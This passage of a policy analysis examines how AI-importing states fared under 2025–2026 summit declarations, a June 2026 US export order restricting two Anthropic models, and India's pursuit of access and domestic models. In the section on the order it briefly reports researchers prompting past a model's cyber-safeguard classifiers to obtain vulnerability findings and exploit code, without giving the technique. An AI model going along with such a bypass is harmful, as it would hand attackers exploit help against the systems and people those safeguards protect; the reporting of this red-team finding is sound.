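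Kratsios offered them American technology instead. Several US agencies would help finance purchases, the Peace Corps would send technical volunteers, and a new scheme would let a partner country's own AI companies supply part of the package. Kratsios called this "real AI sovereignty", meaning that a country owns and uses the best available technology while its own firms develop. In the speech, he did not make these offers conditional on opposing safety rules, and he did not promise to keep supplying a customer after a political dispute.

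Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) describes the American signature as a possible sign that Washington will accept voluntary cooperation while rejecting binding rules. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told AFP that American support, after the refusal in Paris, marked the agenda as "AI-industry approved" and unlikely to protect the public, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026). Kak's view is well supported, since the text would not require any company to change anything. But the industry's approval does not prove that the industry wrote the text, because a declaration undemanding enough for 90 countries to sign would probably suit the industry anyway.

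In New Delhi, frontier developers and Indian firms made their own promises to publish anonymised data on how people use AI and to improve testing in underrepresented languages, as Nolan (2026) reported in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, complained to Nolan that delegates had urgently discussed loss of control and threats to national security in the corridors, but that neither had reached the official outcome. Importing states had wanted language testing, since ministers in Seoul had asked for tests that reflected cultural and linguistic diversity. Such testing also helps vendors sell in those countries, so the companies gave up little by agreeing to it.

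### Did importing states trade safety for access?

Importing states may have given up safety language in return for access to AI and an American signature. Governments signed strong texts while Washington supported them, then signed a weak one in New Delhi that Washington could accept. The New Delhi text also omitted much of what Washington had disliked in Paris, including the commitment to a UN dialogue and the references to gender equality and linguistic diversity. It still mentioned energy, but mostly in terms of efficiency and cost. India had co-chaired the Paris summit, where its prime minister had called for collective "governance and standards", so the multilateral language was probably removed partly because of Washington.

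The claim that states signed to gain access to AI is much weaker. The signatories in New Delhi agreed that affordable AI resources were important, but no producer state promised chips, export licences or uninterrupted service. Kratsios's programmes were available to partner countries whatever the declaration contained. Iran, Cuba and Russia also signed, though under sanctions they could hardly have expected American chips as a reward. Many governments probably believed in wider access anyway, and they gave up nothing by saying so in writing.

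India more plausibly wanted an American signature. It was seeking a long list that included every major country, which gave bargaining power to any major country that might not sign. The United States had already refused once, so India had to take seriously that it might refuse again. A small importer's absence would have mattered much less. Nigeria, South Africa and Thailand all signed in Paris but are missing from the New Delhi list, and India still announced a record number of signatories. Their absence may have had nothing to do with the text.

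But most of the safety language had disappeared a year earlier, from a text that Washington refused to sign, and the French host's own plans explain much of that change. President Emmanuel Macron wanted a summit about opportunity and announced more than €109 billion of investment commitments. India used its summit in much the same way. Its government expected more than $200 billion of investment within two years, and *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026) described the event as partly a trade fair and an advertisement for the host. Each host's text reflected what it wanted to be known for, as when Britain used Bletchley to present itself as a leader in safety.

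The growth of the meetings pushed in the same direction. According to CSIS, Bletchley was capped at 100 participants representing about 30 countries, while Paris had more than 1,000 from over 100 countries, which made agreement much harder. India then sought signatures from states as far apart politically as Israel and Iran. But numbers alone cannot explain the change. The United States and China both signed a text about catastrophic harm in 2023, and India could still have repeated its wording in a room of 90 governments if the new American administration had been willing to sign it.

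Four summits are too few to separate these influences, because the host, the number of countries and the American government all changed within two years. Most likely, the change of government in Washington limited what the United States would sign, and the hosts, who were more interested in investment, had little reason to press for more. Dependence may have made importing states less inclined to object, but the declarations contain no direct evidence of this.

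The declarations count against the prediction that importing states would ask for stricter safety rules than producers. When France and India led the drafting, they wrote mostly about growth and access. Both may have wanted strict rules but thought them unobtainable. In New Delhi, Leicht told Perrigo that frontier development is so concentrated that nothing forces a global conversation about it. If importing states share that view, they may see no point in using a summit to make demands they cannot enforce.

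A signature on a non-binding text is weak evidence of a government's position. It shows that the government found nothing in the text objectionable enough to refuse, and perhaps that it wanted to be seen among the signatories. It does not show whether the government would accept the same words in a treaty or act on them at home. The Seoul ministers hoped to have proposals on severe risks before the Paris summit, but the Paris statement nine months later contained none. A refusal is more informative because the government has to explain it in public, although Britain's refusal in Paris shows that the stated reason may not be the real one.

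### The military summit in A Coruña

The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summit met in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, two weeks before the New Delhi summit, and neither producer state, the United States or China, signed its declaration. The text was also non-binding but was more concrete than New Delhi's, with 20 principles that included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and robust testing. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed on the day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report. The *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), published by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, later listed 45 signatories.

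The two earlier military summits drew more endorsements. More than 50 countries endorsed the first text, in The Hague in 2023, and more than 60 endorsed the second, in Seoul in 2024, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore. The United States signed both. RSIS uses endorsements to gauge how far states want limits on military AI, and finds the drop worrying.

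Several delegates told Reuters that uncertainty about relations between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitate to sign. This is closer to direct testimony than anything from the AI summits, though these countries were probably thinking more about military protection than about cloud contracts. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, gave a different reason, that some states were uncomfortable with the more concrete policies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves if their adversaries do not.

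Even so, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Canada, Germany and Ukraine signed without the United States, on which they depend for weapons or protection as well as AI. Britain also signed, a year after joining the United States in refusing to sign in Paris, so it does not simply copy Washington. Of the 45 signatories, 39 also signed in New Delhi, which suggests that many importing states will support both specific limits and vague promises if a host proposes them.

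India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates signed in New Delhi but are missing from the A Coruña list. All three have wanted American chips, but their absence is not clear evidence that this dependence kept them in step with Washington. Brazil and Indonesia are missing as well, and any government with military ambitions may prefer to keep its options open. The UAE had also signed in Paris against Washington's wishes, though that meant endorsing wider access to AI rather than limits on its own armed forces.

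## The June 2026 US order that cut off foreign access to two AI models

Signing a summit declaration placed almost no burden on a government, but a US safety decision in June 2026 did burden states that import AI. The order, which stood for 18 days, barred foreigners from the two newest models of Anthropic, a leading American developer. The governments whose citizens lost access appear to have had no part in the decision.

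### How foreign institutions got access

In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Mythos. It limited access to selected customers because the model could beat human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws, as Gillies and Ma (2026) reported in *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*. About 50 organisations used an early version, Claude Mythos Preview, to search their own code under a programme called Project Glasswing, and found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

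On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Many ran or supplied power, water, healthcare and communications systems. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect over 100 million people. The newly admitted countries included France, Canada, Japan and India, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic brings its most powerful Mythos AI model to India*.

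Governments influenced who got access. Japan's finance minister, Katayama Satsuki, told reporters that the US Treasury had agreed to include the Japanese government and some Japanese banks, as US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had promised about three weeks earlier (Japan's Financial Services Agency, *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance*, 2026). Katayama called Anthropic a private company "at least in principle", with the American government taking the lead. Japan's access therefore depended on a promise between two finance ministries, which is less reliable than a treaty or a published rule.

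On 9 June, Anthropic released two models built on one underlying system. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like attempted cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it.

### The letter of 12 June

Researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic investor, found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code to exploit one of them. Officials in Washington learned of the findings, and tense calls with Anthropic followed. A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

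Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then signed a letter requiring a government licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane.

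According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company shut off both models for Americans too because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". A vendor can usually guess which country a request comes from, but not the user's nationality. Blocking all traffic from abroad would still have let foreigners in the United States use the models. Nationality is even harder to verify for business accounts, since one account may serve hundreds of employees of many nationalities.

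Lutnick's letter was an "is-informed" letter. The Commerce Department usually controls exports through published rules that bind every company, but the law also lets it inform a single company that certain transactions need a licence. The department does not publish these letters and has used them fairly regularly to restrict chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

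The letter's scope surprised lawyers. The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). It had also told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software over the internet was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked that power.

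The order's scope was also hard to reconcile with its legal basis. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog pointed out that one of the two provisions Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence services in a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Yet the order also covered civilians in countries outside that set, such as Canada. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. In a letter of 18 June that Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) published, members of the House of Representatives asked what the order's factual basis was and whether the department had skipped a required consultation.

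### Was the order good for safety?

The stated reason for the order was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dawn. The method for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards made this more urgent because it might give anyone with an account some of the abilities that Anthropic had reserved for Mythos 5.

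Anthropic replied on the day of the order that the flaws were minor, the technique was narrow, and other public models could find the same flaws without any trick. When it later tested this claim, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

Anthropic ran these tests on its own product, though nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts made a similar case in an open letter to the government. Anthropic also says that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong. Some observers suspected another motive for the order, because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February. The order may have had both a sincere safety purpose and an unfriendly one.

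Anthropic said the government should have the power to block unsafe models, through a process set out in law, with clear criteria and technical evidence. It warned that if the government withdrew every model for one narrow bypass, almost all new releases would halt, since no developer can make a model impossible to trick.

The order's effect on importing states depends on whether officials or Anthropic were right. If officials were right, the order denied foreign defenders a valuable tool but also kept it from foreign attackers, some of whom would have attacked those states. If Anthropic was right, the order protected nobody, because an attacker could get the same help from a Chinese model. The public evidence favours Anthropic's view, but the company supplied most of it.

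### How the order ended

On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter, in which he found that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for some trusted partners to use Mythos 5, as Reddie (2026) reported in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Fable 5 stayed offline. The partners were all American organisations, but the exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. A French engineer at an exempted American power company could therefore use Mythos 5 again, but a French power company could not.

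On the same day, another developer, which Mayer Brown does not name, limited the launch of its next models at the government's request, without an export order. It released them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and described this as a short-term step towards wider release. The effect on foreign customers was much the same, so switching from Anthropic to this vendor would not have helped them.

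The department withdrew the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the US government early access to its most capable models, faster warnings about ways around the safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research. It made no matching promises to foreign governments in the same announcement.

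Foreign partners also waited longer for Mythos 5. When the order ended, only a set of American organisations had regained access, and Anthropic was still discussing access for international partners with officials. Two days later, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) described the administration as still blocking allies from the most powerful models. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the lifting of the order a major change after repeated "flip-flopping". Such a quick reversal is welcome to customers but gives them little idea of what Washington will do next time.

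### What the importing governments wanted

Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend after the order lobbying the White House for an exemption, and a source put its chances at zero, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*, which cited the Telegraph. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that American officials had indicated they were more likely to lift the order for everyone than to make an exception. Britain had an unusually good claim to an exemption because its AI Security Institute had worked with Anthropic to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. If the Telegraph's source was right, this direct contribution to the model's safety earned Britain no special treatment.

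Japan also sought preferential treatment, but it was more worried about the danger from the models. On 16 June, Katayama said that having the new models available worldwide for even three days might have increased the risk to Japan's financial system. The United States had not yet given Japan an official explanation. Katayama said that if Washington controlled what information came out, Japan would be content to receive it on "a most-favored basis", meaning on terms as good as any other country's. According to the transcript from Japan's Financial Services Agency, the minister also played down a possible interruption to Japan's own testing. The testing used Mythos Preview, and Anthropic had said the order did not affect its other models.

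Katayama mentioned in the same answer that OpenAI's chief technology officer was in Japan that day. Japanese institutions already had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so they had an alternative when Anthropic's models became unavailable. But GPT-5.5 is also American, so it would not help in a dispute between the US and Japan.

Canada made no public request to Washington. Prime Minister Mark Carney said that "nobody has done anything wrong" but that Canada would be at fault if it didn't learn the lesson and diversify. AI dependence may partly explain this mild response, but Canada also sends more than 70% of its exports to the United States, and their trade agreement was up for renewal. Carney had been urging Canadian businesses to diversify their trade well before the order, and Canada's national AI strategy, which promised Canadians a choice of tools, came out shortly before it.

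France was the most critical of the four. Newsday (2026) reported that President Emmanuel Macron thought it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models but called their reaction "strictly nationalist". He pleaded with Donald Trump not to keep the best AI at home, and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed. France has its own developer, Mistral, so Macron could promote a domestic industry while complaining about a foreign one. He might well have said something similar without the order.

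None of the four governments defended the order, which is weak evidence against the prediction that dependent states move towards their supplier's position. None retaliated either. They mostly asked for access, although Japan and France also treated the models as a real danger and wanted Washington to share what it knew.

### What the G7 agreed at Évian

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, met in Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June, while the models were still offline. The United States had just cut off the other six governments' access. The chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind joined them for lunch on the last day. Sam Altman of OpenAI urged the leaders not to cede their responsibilities "to AI labs like mine" and proposed an international forum to set testing standards.

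G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme under which other countries or companies could use advanced American models for cyber-defence, as Stargardter (2026) reported in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. Macron argued that broader access was in Washington's interest because nobody would buy American AI if it might be shut off at any moment. The meeting did not adopt the scheme, and Macron said only that there should be progress in the coming weeks.

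The G7 issued nine statements, on subjects from Ukraine to cancer, and none was about frontier AI. The closest was a paragraph in the G7's *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026), which calls for finance ministers and central bankers to discuss the risks and opportunities of AI further, and for a group of cyber experts to share more information. The paragraph does not mention access, the order, or any test that a model must pass. The statement also opposes "arbitrary export restrictions" and promises to reduce "excessive dependencies", but the first phrase appears in a passage about energy and the second in a passage about subsidies and industrial overcapacity, which are complaints the G7 usually makes about China.

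Some accounts credit the summit with more. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, writes that leaders unanimously agreed to impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing AI models. That language comes from the G7's *Leaders' call on a safer digital space for minors* (2026), where the evaluations are meant to measure the effect on minors' safety. It does not cover cyberattacks or who may withdraw a model.

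Macron described a further agreement that is not recorded in any text. Democracies would build a platform to set common standards and share what they learned about cyber risks, and ministers would finalise it in September, according to the transcript, G7 Research Group's *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic* (2026). Aidan Gomez of the Canadian developer Cohere, who was also at the lunch, remembered a vaguer consensus that "we need something".

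### Binding guarantees or other suppliers

Importing states could conclude from the order that they need binding guarantees of access and a say in the safety decisions that affect them. An unconditional guarantee is a bad idea because it would oblige a producer state to keep supplying a model it had good reason to think dangerous. A say in the decisions is more practical. Washington could promise to warn allies before it acts and show them the evidence, agree with them in advance on what justifies a withdrawal, and restore foreign defenders' access when it restores American defenders' access.

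Companies rather than governments have started the technical groundwork for such an agreement. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to rate the severity of a bypass by how much ability it gives an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could find it. If governments had agreed on a similar scale before June, the argument over Fable 5 could have been about the bypass's score. Importing states have a strong interest in helping to write the scale but no obvious way to insist on a role.

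Macron came closest to using leverage when he warned about lost sales. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* makes a related argument, that the United States cannot easily export its whole AI stack while refusing foreigners the best part of it. This may have influenced officials who were trying to sell that stack, but there is no direct evidence that it shortened the order. Anthropic attributes the outcome to a technical fix and its work with the US government. The threat of lost sales is also weak as long as customers have no comparable alternative.

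Carney and Macron both also concluded that states should buy from someone else or build at home. Unlike a guarantee, this doesn't need Washington's consent, and a better fallback also strengthens a state's position if it later asks for rules. But the order is a poor argument for replacing ordinary services, because Anthropic's other models kept working throughout. A tax office that lost Fable 5 could go back to the model it had used a week earlier. Cyber-defenders had more to lose, but a lagging domestic model would also serve them worst. The better reason to diversify is that, even with the letter withdrawn, the department's legal theory could reach far beyond two new models.

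Few of these statements had clearly led to new policy by late 2026. Canada's strategy predates the order, as do the European Commission's proposals to reduce its reliance on American technology. Japan's government had a draft of a revised national AI plan on 19 June, with sections on strengthening domestic development and leading AI governance (Cabinet Office, 2026), but the original plan dates from December 2025, and officials could hardly have conceived the revision in a week. None of the four governments appears to have obtained a binding promise of access or a formal say in future withdrawals. Anthropic reportedly did not let Britain's AI Security Institute test Mythos 5.1 before its launch in September, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

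The order also complicates the case for a safety regime, because it was a tougher control on frontier developers and it hurt importing states, which otherwise seem likely to push for such controls. A government that saw Washington withdraw a model in the name of safety, without explaining the decision to its allies, has some reason to see the next safety proposal as a threat to its supply. If it responds by running open-weight models on its own machines, the next order will not affect those models, even if the danger is real that time.

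## India

By industry estimates, India is Anthropic's second-largest market, so the June order disrupted more businesses there than in most importing states. Four months earlier, the Indian government had signed an AI partnership with Washington. Foreign suppliers had refused India technology before, including nuclear fuel and supercomputers, and its government had usually put up with the refusal rather than accept their conditions.

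### What India buys and what it offers

The Indian government has assembled more than 38,000 AI chips for startups and researchers to use at subsidised prices. Nvidia made most of them, and AMD and Intel supplied others, according to Business Today. Sarvam, a Bengaluru company and the best-known Indian developer, trained its leading models on thousands of Nvidia chips with Nvidia's training software. Analysts told the magazine that Washington would struggle to disable chips already in India, because contracts protect them. It could much more easily withhold the next generation of chips, software updates and technical support.

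Indian companies also rent American models directly. Anthropic serves Indian customers from Amazon's data centres in the country and owns none there (Lakshmi 2026, *Explained*). On 11 June, the day before the American order, Tata Consultancy Services, one of India's largest software exporters, announced that it would train 50,000 employees to use Anthropic's Claude models.

India's main offer in return is its market, though estimates of that market's value to Anthropic differ. *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (Gupta, 2026) ranks it second-largest by consumption, while Lakshmi put India at 5.8% of the company's customer base in 2025. Both could be right if Americans make up most of the customers and the rest are spread across many countries. Anthropic opened a Bengaluru office and made three senior Indian hires in seven months, so it clearly wants the business, but it could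 survive losing a market of that size.

India also supplies engineers and sites for data centres. C. Raja Mohan, a foreign-policy scholar, notes in *India and the United States* that Indian engineers at the American memory-chip maker Micron have contributed nearly 2,000 patents since 2019. Google plans to spend $15 billion on a gigawatt-scale AI hub in Visakhapatnam. Raja Mohan's view that India's workforce, data and market make it indispensable to Washington seems too strong for the next few years. The hub would leave both sides vulnerable, because Google could not move a finished data centre out of India and India could not run it for long without Google.

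### The IndiaAI models

The government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of ₹10,372 crore, about $1.25 billion, to pay for shared computing, datasets, training and a set of Indian models. By July 2026 officials had picked 20 model proposals to support, 12 for large language models and eight for smaller ones, according to *IndiaAI Mission* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency ANI on a ministerial answer to Parliament. Twelve startups are building them.

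| Developer | Models released in 2026 | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| Sarvam | 30 and 105 billion parameters | General purpose, open to download |
| Soket | EKA-1 | Coding, reasoning and agent tasks in 22 Indian languages and English |
| ZenteiQ | Dhīr, 2 and 5 billion parameters | Document work without an internet connection, including on phones |
| Chariot | Chariot-1 | Text, plus speech in English and ten Indian languages |

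These models are most competitive in Indian languages. Language models break text into pieces called tokens, and a sentence with more tokens takes more computing power to process. Software built mainly for English tends to split Indian scripts into many tokens. Chariot's developers mapped 1,012 characters from 12 scripts onto a shared alphabet of 350 letters, which cut the number of tokens by up to 2.5 times compared with OpenAI's system, according to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026). They also reported a 5–8% performance gain on Indian languages for the same computing power. A state government that wants a helpline in Odia might reasonably prefer such a model even if access to American models were guaranteed.

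The programme is much further from the frontier in general ability. Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models in* (2026) cites an official who said that some Indian models had reached up to 80% of the capacity of leading systems, but did not say on what test. Several of the chosen companies expect to need another 12 to 15 months to release their models. The government eventually aims to have 100,000 chips for the whole country, about as many as in a single cluster for frontier training.

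Krishnan, the IT ministry's top civil servant, has said that indigenous AI models strengthen India's strategic autonomy (IANS, *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models*, 2026). They do so mostly for routine services. If Washington cut off every American model, Indian ministries could keep a translation service or a document search running on Indian models, but they would have no domestic equivalent of Mythos.

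### From Paris to the partnership with Washington

At the Paris summit in February 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for global governance and standards. According to The Wire, Krishnan told reporters there that India's focus had to be "primarily on innovation" and that regulation was secondary for now because existing laws covered part of the problem. Modi also said in his speech that governance meant promoting innovation as well as managing risk, and that computing power, talent, data and money were most lacking in the global South.

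India took a similar line at the United Nations in September 2024, when Modi asked the Summit of the Future for balanced global regulation of technology that respected national sovereignty. India has been much warier of limits that might affect its armed forces. In December 2023, only India, Russia, Belarus and Mali voted against a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons that mainly asked for a report. India preferred to keep the subject in the existing weapons talks in Geneva. The United States voted in favour, so India's vote cannot have been a concession to its main AI supplier.

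India's domestic guidelines are voluntary, but they cover more dangers than the declaration from the summit it hosted in New Delhi. The committee that drafted them concluded that existing law could handle many AI risks and recommended putting responsible innovation before caution, other things being equal. The risks it listed included cyberattacks, threats to critical infrastructure and loss of control over AI systems. It recommended mandatory human oversight in sensitive sectors, and proposed a national database of AI incidents and more resources for the country's AI Safety Institute. The government's press office published a summary, *India AI Governance Guidelines* (PIB, 2026), on 15 February, less than a week before the declaration, so Indian officials had considered these dangers and left them out of the summit text.

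On 20 February, during the New Delhi summit, India joined Pax Silica, the American-led group for securing chip supply chains, and signed the India-US AI Opportunity Partnership. The text, which Kerala Kaumudi's *Crucial joint announcement; India and the US emerging as key strategic partners* (2026) published, has three priorities:

- **Regulation.** Both governments pledge to adopt rules that promote innovation and investment, and to let companies test and expand quickly.
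- **Physical supply.** They plan joint work on energy, critical minerals, skilled labour and chipmaking.
- **Private enterprise.** They intend to encourage investment in data centres and to cooperate on "access to compute and processors for AI".

The two governments also say that they want to move beyond "the paralysis of fear" and that failing to lead in AI is a significant risk for the free world. They do not promise safety tests, exchanges of information about dangerous models or warning before a cut-off, and they do not specify a quantity of chips or a change to export licences. They "pledge" to adopt friendly regulation but only "intend" to cooperate on access to chips, which India cared about more. Neither promise is legally binding.

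Access to chips had been a grievance for India since January 2025, when the Biden administration's worldwide rule put it in the middle group of countries and capped its imports. Raja Mohan presents the partnership as a reversal of that treatment. But Washington had already dropped the rule for everyone, so India did not need to sign to escape the cap, though signing may have made a new one less likely.

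Trade may also explain the American tone of the text. A few weeks earlier, Donald Trump had said he would cut the tariff on Indian goods from 25% to 18% and drop a further 25% imposed over India's purchases of Russian oil (Roy, 2026, *India joins U.S. ‘Pax Silica’ semiconductor alliance easing tariff and energy tensions*). Those cuts were worth far more to Indian exporters than any wording on regulation. India might well have accepted the text to protect the trade deal even if it had bought no American AI.

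Washington later offered similar language to other countries. In June, 35 countries signed a joint statement on AI opportunity (South Asian Herald, 2026). In its milder opening, the signatories want an approach that "promotes entrepreneurship and innovation" (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*), whereas India had agreed to one that was "unapologetically friendly" to both.

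### The June order and the American assurance

The order revived a years-old argument among Indian technologists about self-reliance. Mohandas Pai, a former finance chief of the software company Infosys, called for a national AI fund of ₹50,000 crore (about $5 billion) a year and a credit guarantee four times as large. Sridhar Vembu, founder of the software company Zoho, wanted India to use smaller and open models, including Chinese ones. Hemant Mohapatra, a venture capitalist, replied that talent and computing power mattered more than capital. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* reports all three views and notes that none of the proposals had legislation behind it.

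Within three days, the government had also reportedly asked NITI Aayog, its policy think tank, to find the gaps in India's AI strategy and recommend ways to fill them (Kumar, 2026, *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*).

Krishnan raised the cut-off with American officials at a Pax Silica summit in Washington on 25 June, while the order was still in force, and asked for reliable supply for India. "We can't have abrupt cutoffs," he told ANI (*India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability*, 2026), adding that the Americans had explained how they would ensure that access would not be an issue for "trusted partners". Seth's *US assures India over AI 'kill switch' as 'Pax Silica' expands* (2026) reports a slightly stronger version, which he gave to the *South China Morning Post*. Krishnan said the Americans had told him that access to technology, "once it is provided,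 will not be cut off", and he thought that was an assurance.

Krishnan is the only source for the assurance, and neither government has published a text. Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary who ran the summit, instead described a "gradual measured approach" to releasing Anthropic's models safely to India and other partners, according to ANI's *US-India AI Technology Approvals and Security Talks* (2026). Nobody has said who counts as a trusted partner or who decides.

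The condition "once it is provided" also lets Washington withhold models it has not yet supplied. Krishnan said the Americans were considering an internal review of some models before release. With such a review, Washington would have less need to cut off access, because it could decline to supply a model in the first place. When the order ended a few days later, India regained access to Fable 5 but not Mythos 5. This did not break the assurance as Krishnan had described it, at least for Indian organisations that had never had Mythos 5.

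### Checking code with other models

In early July, Krishnan said the IT ministry was negotiating for access to Mythos through Project Glasswing but had to act without waiting for it. CERT-In, the national agency that responds to cyberattacks, had set up an isolated "war room" where staff used other AI models to find and fix weaknesses in critical software. Krishnan called this a dry run for when Mythos arrived, according to IANS's *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026).

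Reports differ on how good the substitutes were. Gupta quoted Krishnan as saying that they were 60–70% as capable as Mythos. In Prokerala's account of the same conference, *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026), Krishnan said that existing models could do 60–70% of the testing. The second claim is easier to believe and more useful. If Mythos finds the deepest flaws, the testing that existing models can't do may be what uncovers the most important ones.

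Krishnan did not name the substitutes. Gupta described them as alternative frontier models, so they were probably foreign. The ministry therefore had a fallback if it lost one vendor, but perhaps none if it lost American vendors in general. Indian companies went a little further and began evaluating Chinese open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 and Qwen, which they could run on their own machines. Jaspreet Bindra, a consultant, warned that Washington might read widespread use of these models as a political signal. Diversifying can therefore carry a political risk for a dependent state, even if nobody threatens it.

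In July, the Indian and Japanese prime ministers also agreed to cooperate on AI, and laboratories in the two countries signed agreements on language-model research, according to The Week (2026). One agreement was between Sarvam and Preferred Networks, a Japanese developer. The partnership may help both countries build better models, but it gives neither a replacement for Mythos, since Japan also imports its frontier models.

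CERT-In got access to Mythos in early November, four months after Krishnan described the negotiations. According to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026), the agency is using limited data in an isolated environment, and ministry sources said it would start slowly because "the cure should not be worse than the problem". The caution makes sense because an agency that uses a foreign model to search its own code for flaws may also be showing those flaws to the vendor.

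The access is India's clearest gain since June, but it is hard to say what earned it. India's large market gives it influence over Anthropic, which had opposed the order and was already eager to sell there. But the decision to lift the restrictions was Washington's, and Washington has wider interests in India but no sales of its own at stake. Neither side has said what India offered in return, if anything.

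Less than a week later, officials told Business Standard that the government might ask critical departments, especially in defence and aerospace, to avoid foreign frontier models completely. No such order has followed. One would fit India's approach, which seems to be to use Indian models for sensitive everyday work and a closely supervised American model to find flaws that the Indian models would miss.

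### Denied technology after 1974

India's problems with depending on foreign technology began long before AI. In May 1974 it exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation, and the main exporting states set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict sales. After Congress tightened American law in 1978, the United States stopped supplying fuel for the power station it had built at Tarapur, and France took over the supply. In the late 1980s the United States refused to sell India the powerful Cray supercomputer it had asked for, and in the early 1990s it pressed Russia not to transfer rocket engine technology to India.

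The denials hurt India but did not bring it into the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it regarded as unfair to states without recognised nuclear weapons. India tested again in 1998, and in 2008 the suppliers' group exempted it from the main restriction. This fits Nicholas Miller's finding that sanctions rarely stop a programme already under way. Indian officials could reasonably conclude that a large state can refuse the rules, endure the penalties and eventually get access on better terms.

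Domestic substitutes had a mixed record. An Indian government laboratory founded in response to the Cray refusal built a parallel supercomputer, PARAM, in about three years. The rocket engine took about two decades. Either timeline would be slow for AI, where a three-year-old model is of little use against an attacker with a new one. Dependence can also return. PIB lists PARAM Siddhi-AI, a descendant of the original machine, among the achievements of India's national programme, but it runs on Nvidia chips.

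The nuclear comparison helps explain India's motives, but American policy differs in the two cases. After 1974, India's wish for autonomy set it against Washington, which wanted nuclear restrictions. On AI, the current American government opposes binding international rules, as does an India that wants to keep its freedom of action. India would therefore behave in almost the same way whether it was giving way to its supplier or following its own tradition.

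Development priorities and autonomy probably explain most of India's reluctance to accept binding rules. Krishnan called regulation secondary in February 2025, a year before the partnership, and India voted against the autonomous-weapons resolution while Washington supported it. Dependence on foreign AI vendors more plausibly affected what India was willing to say in February 2026, when it left out risks listed in its own guidelines and adopted Washington's phrases about fear, though even then the tariff deal may have mattered more.

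Dependence has more clearly affected what India asks for. Since June, its publicly reported requests to Washington have been about access and reliability. It does not appear to have asked for a say in how American agencies test models or decide to withdraw them, although that would make cut-offs easier to predict.
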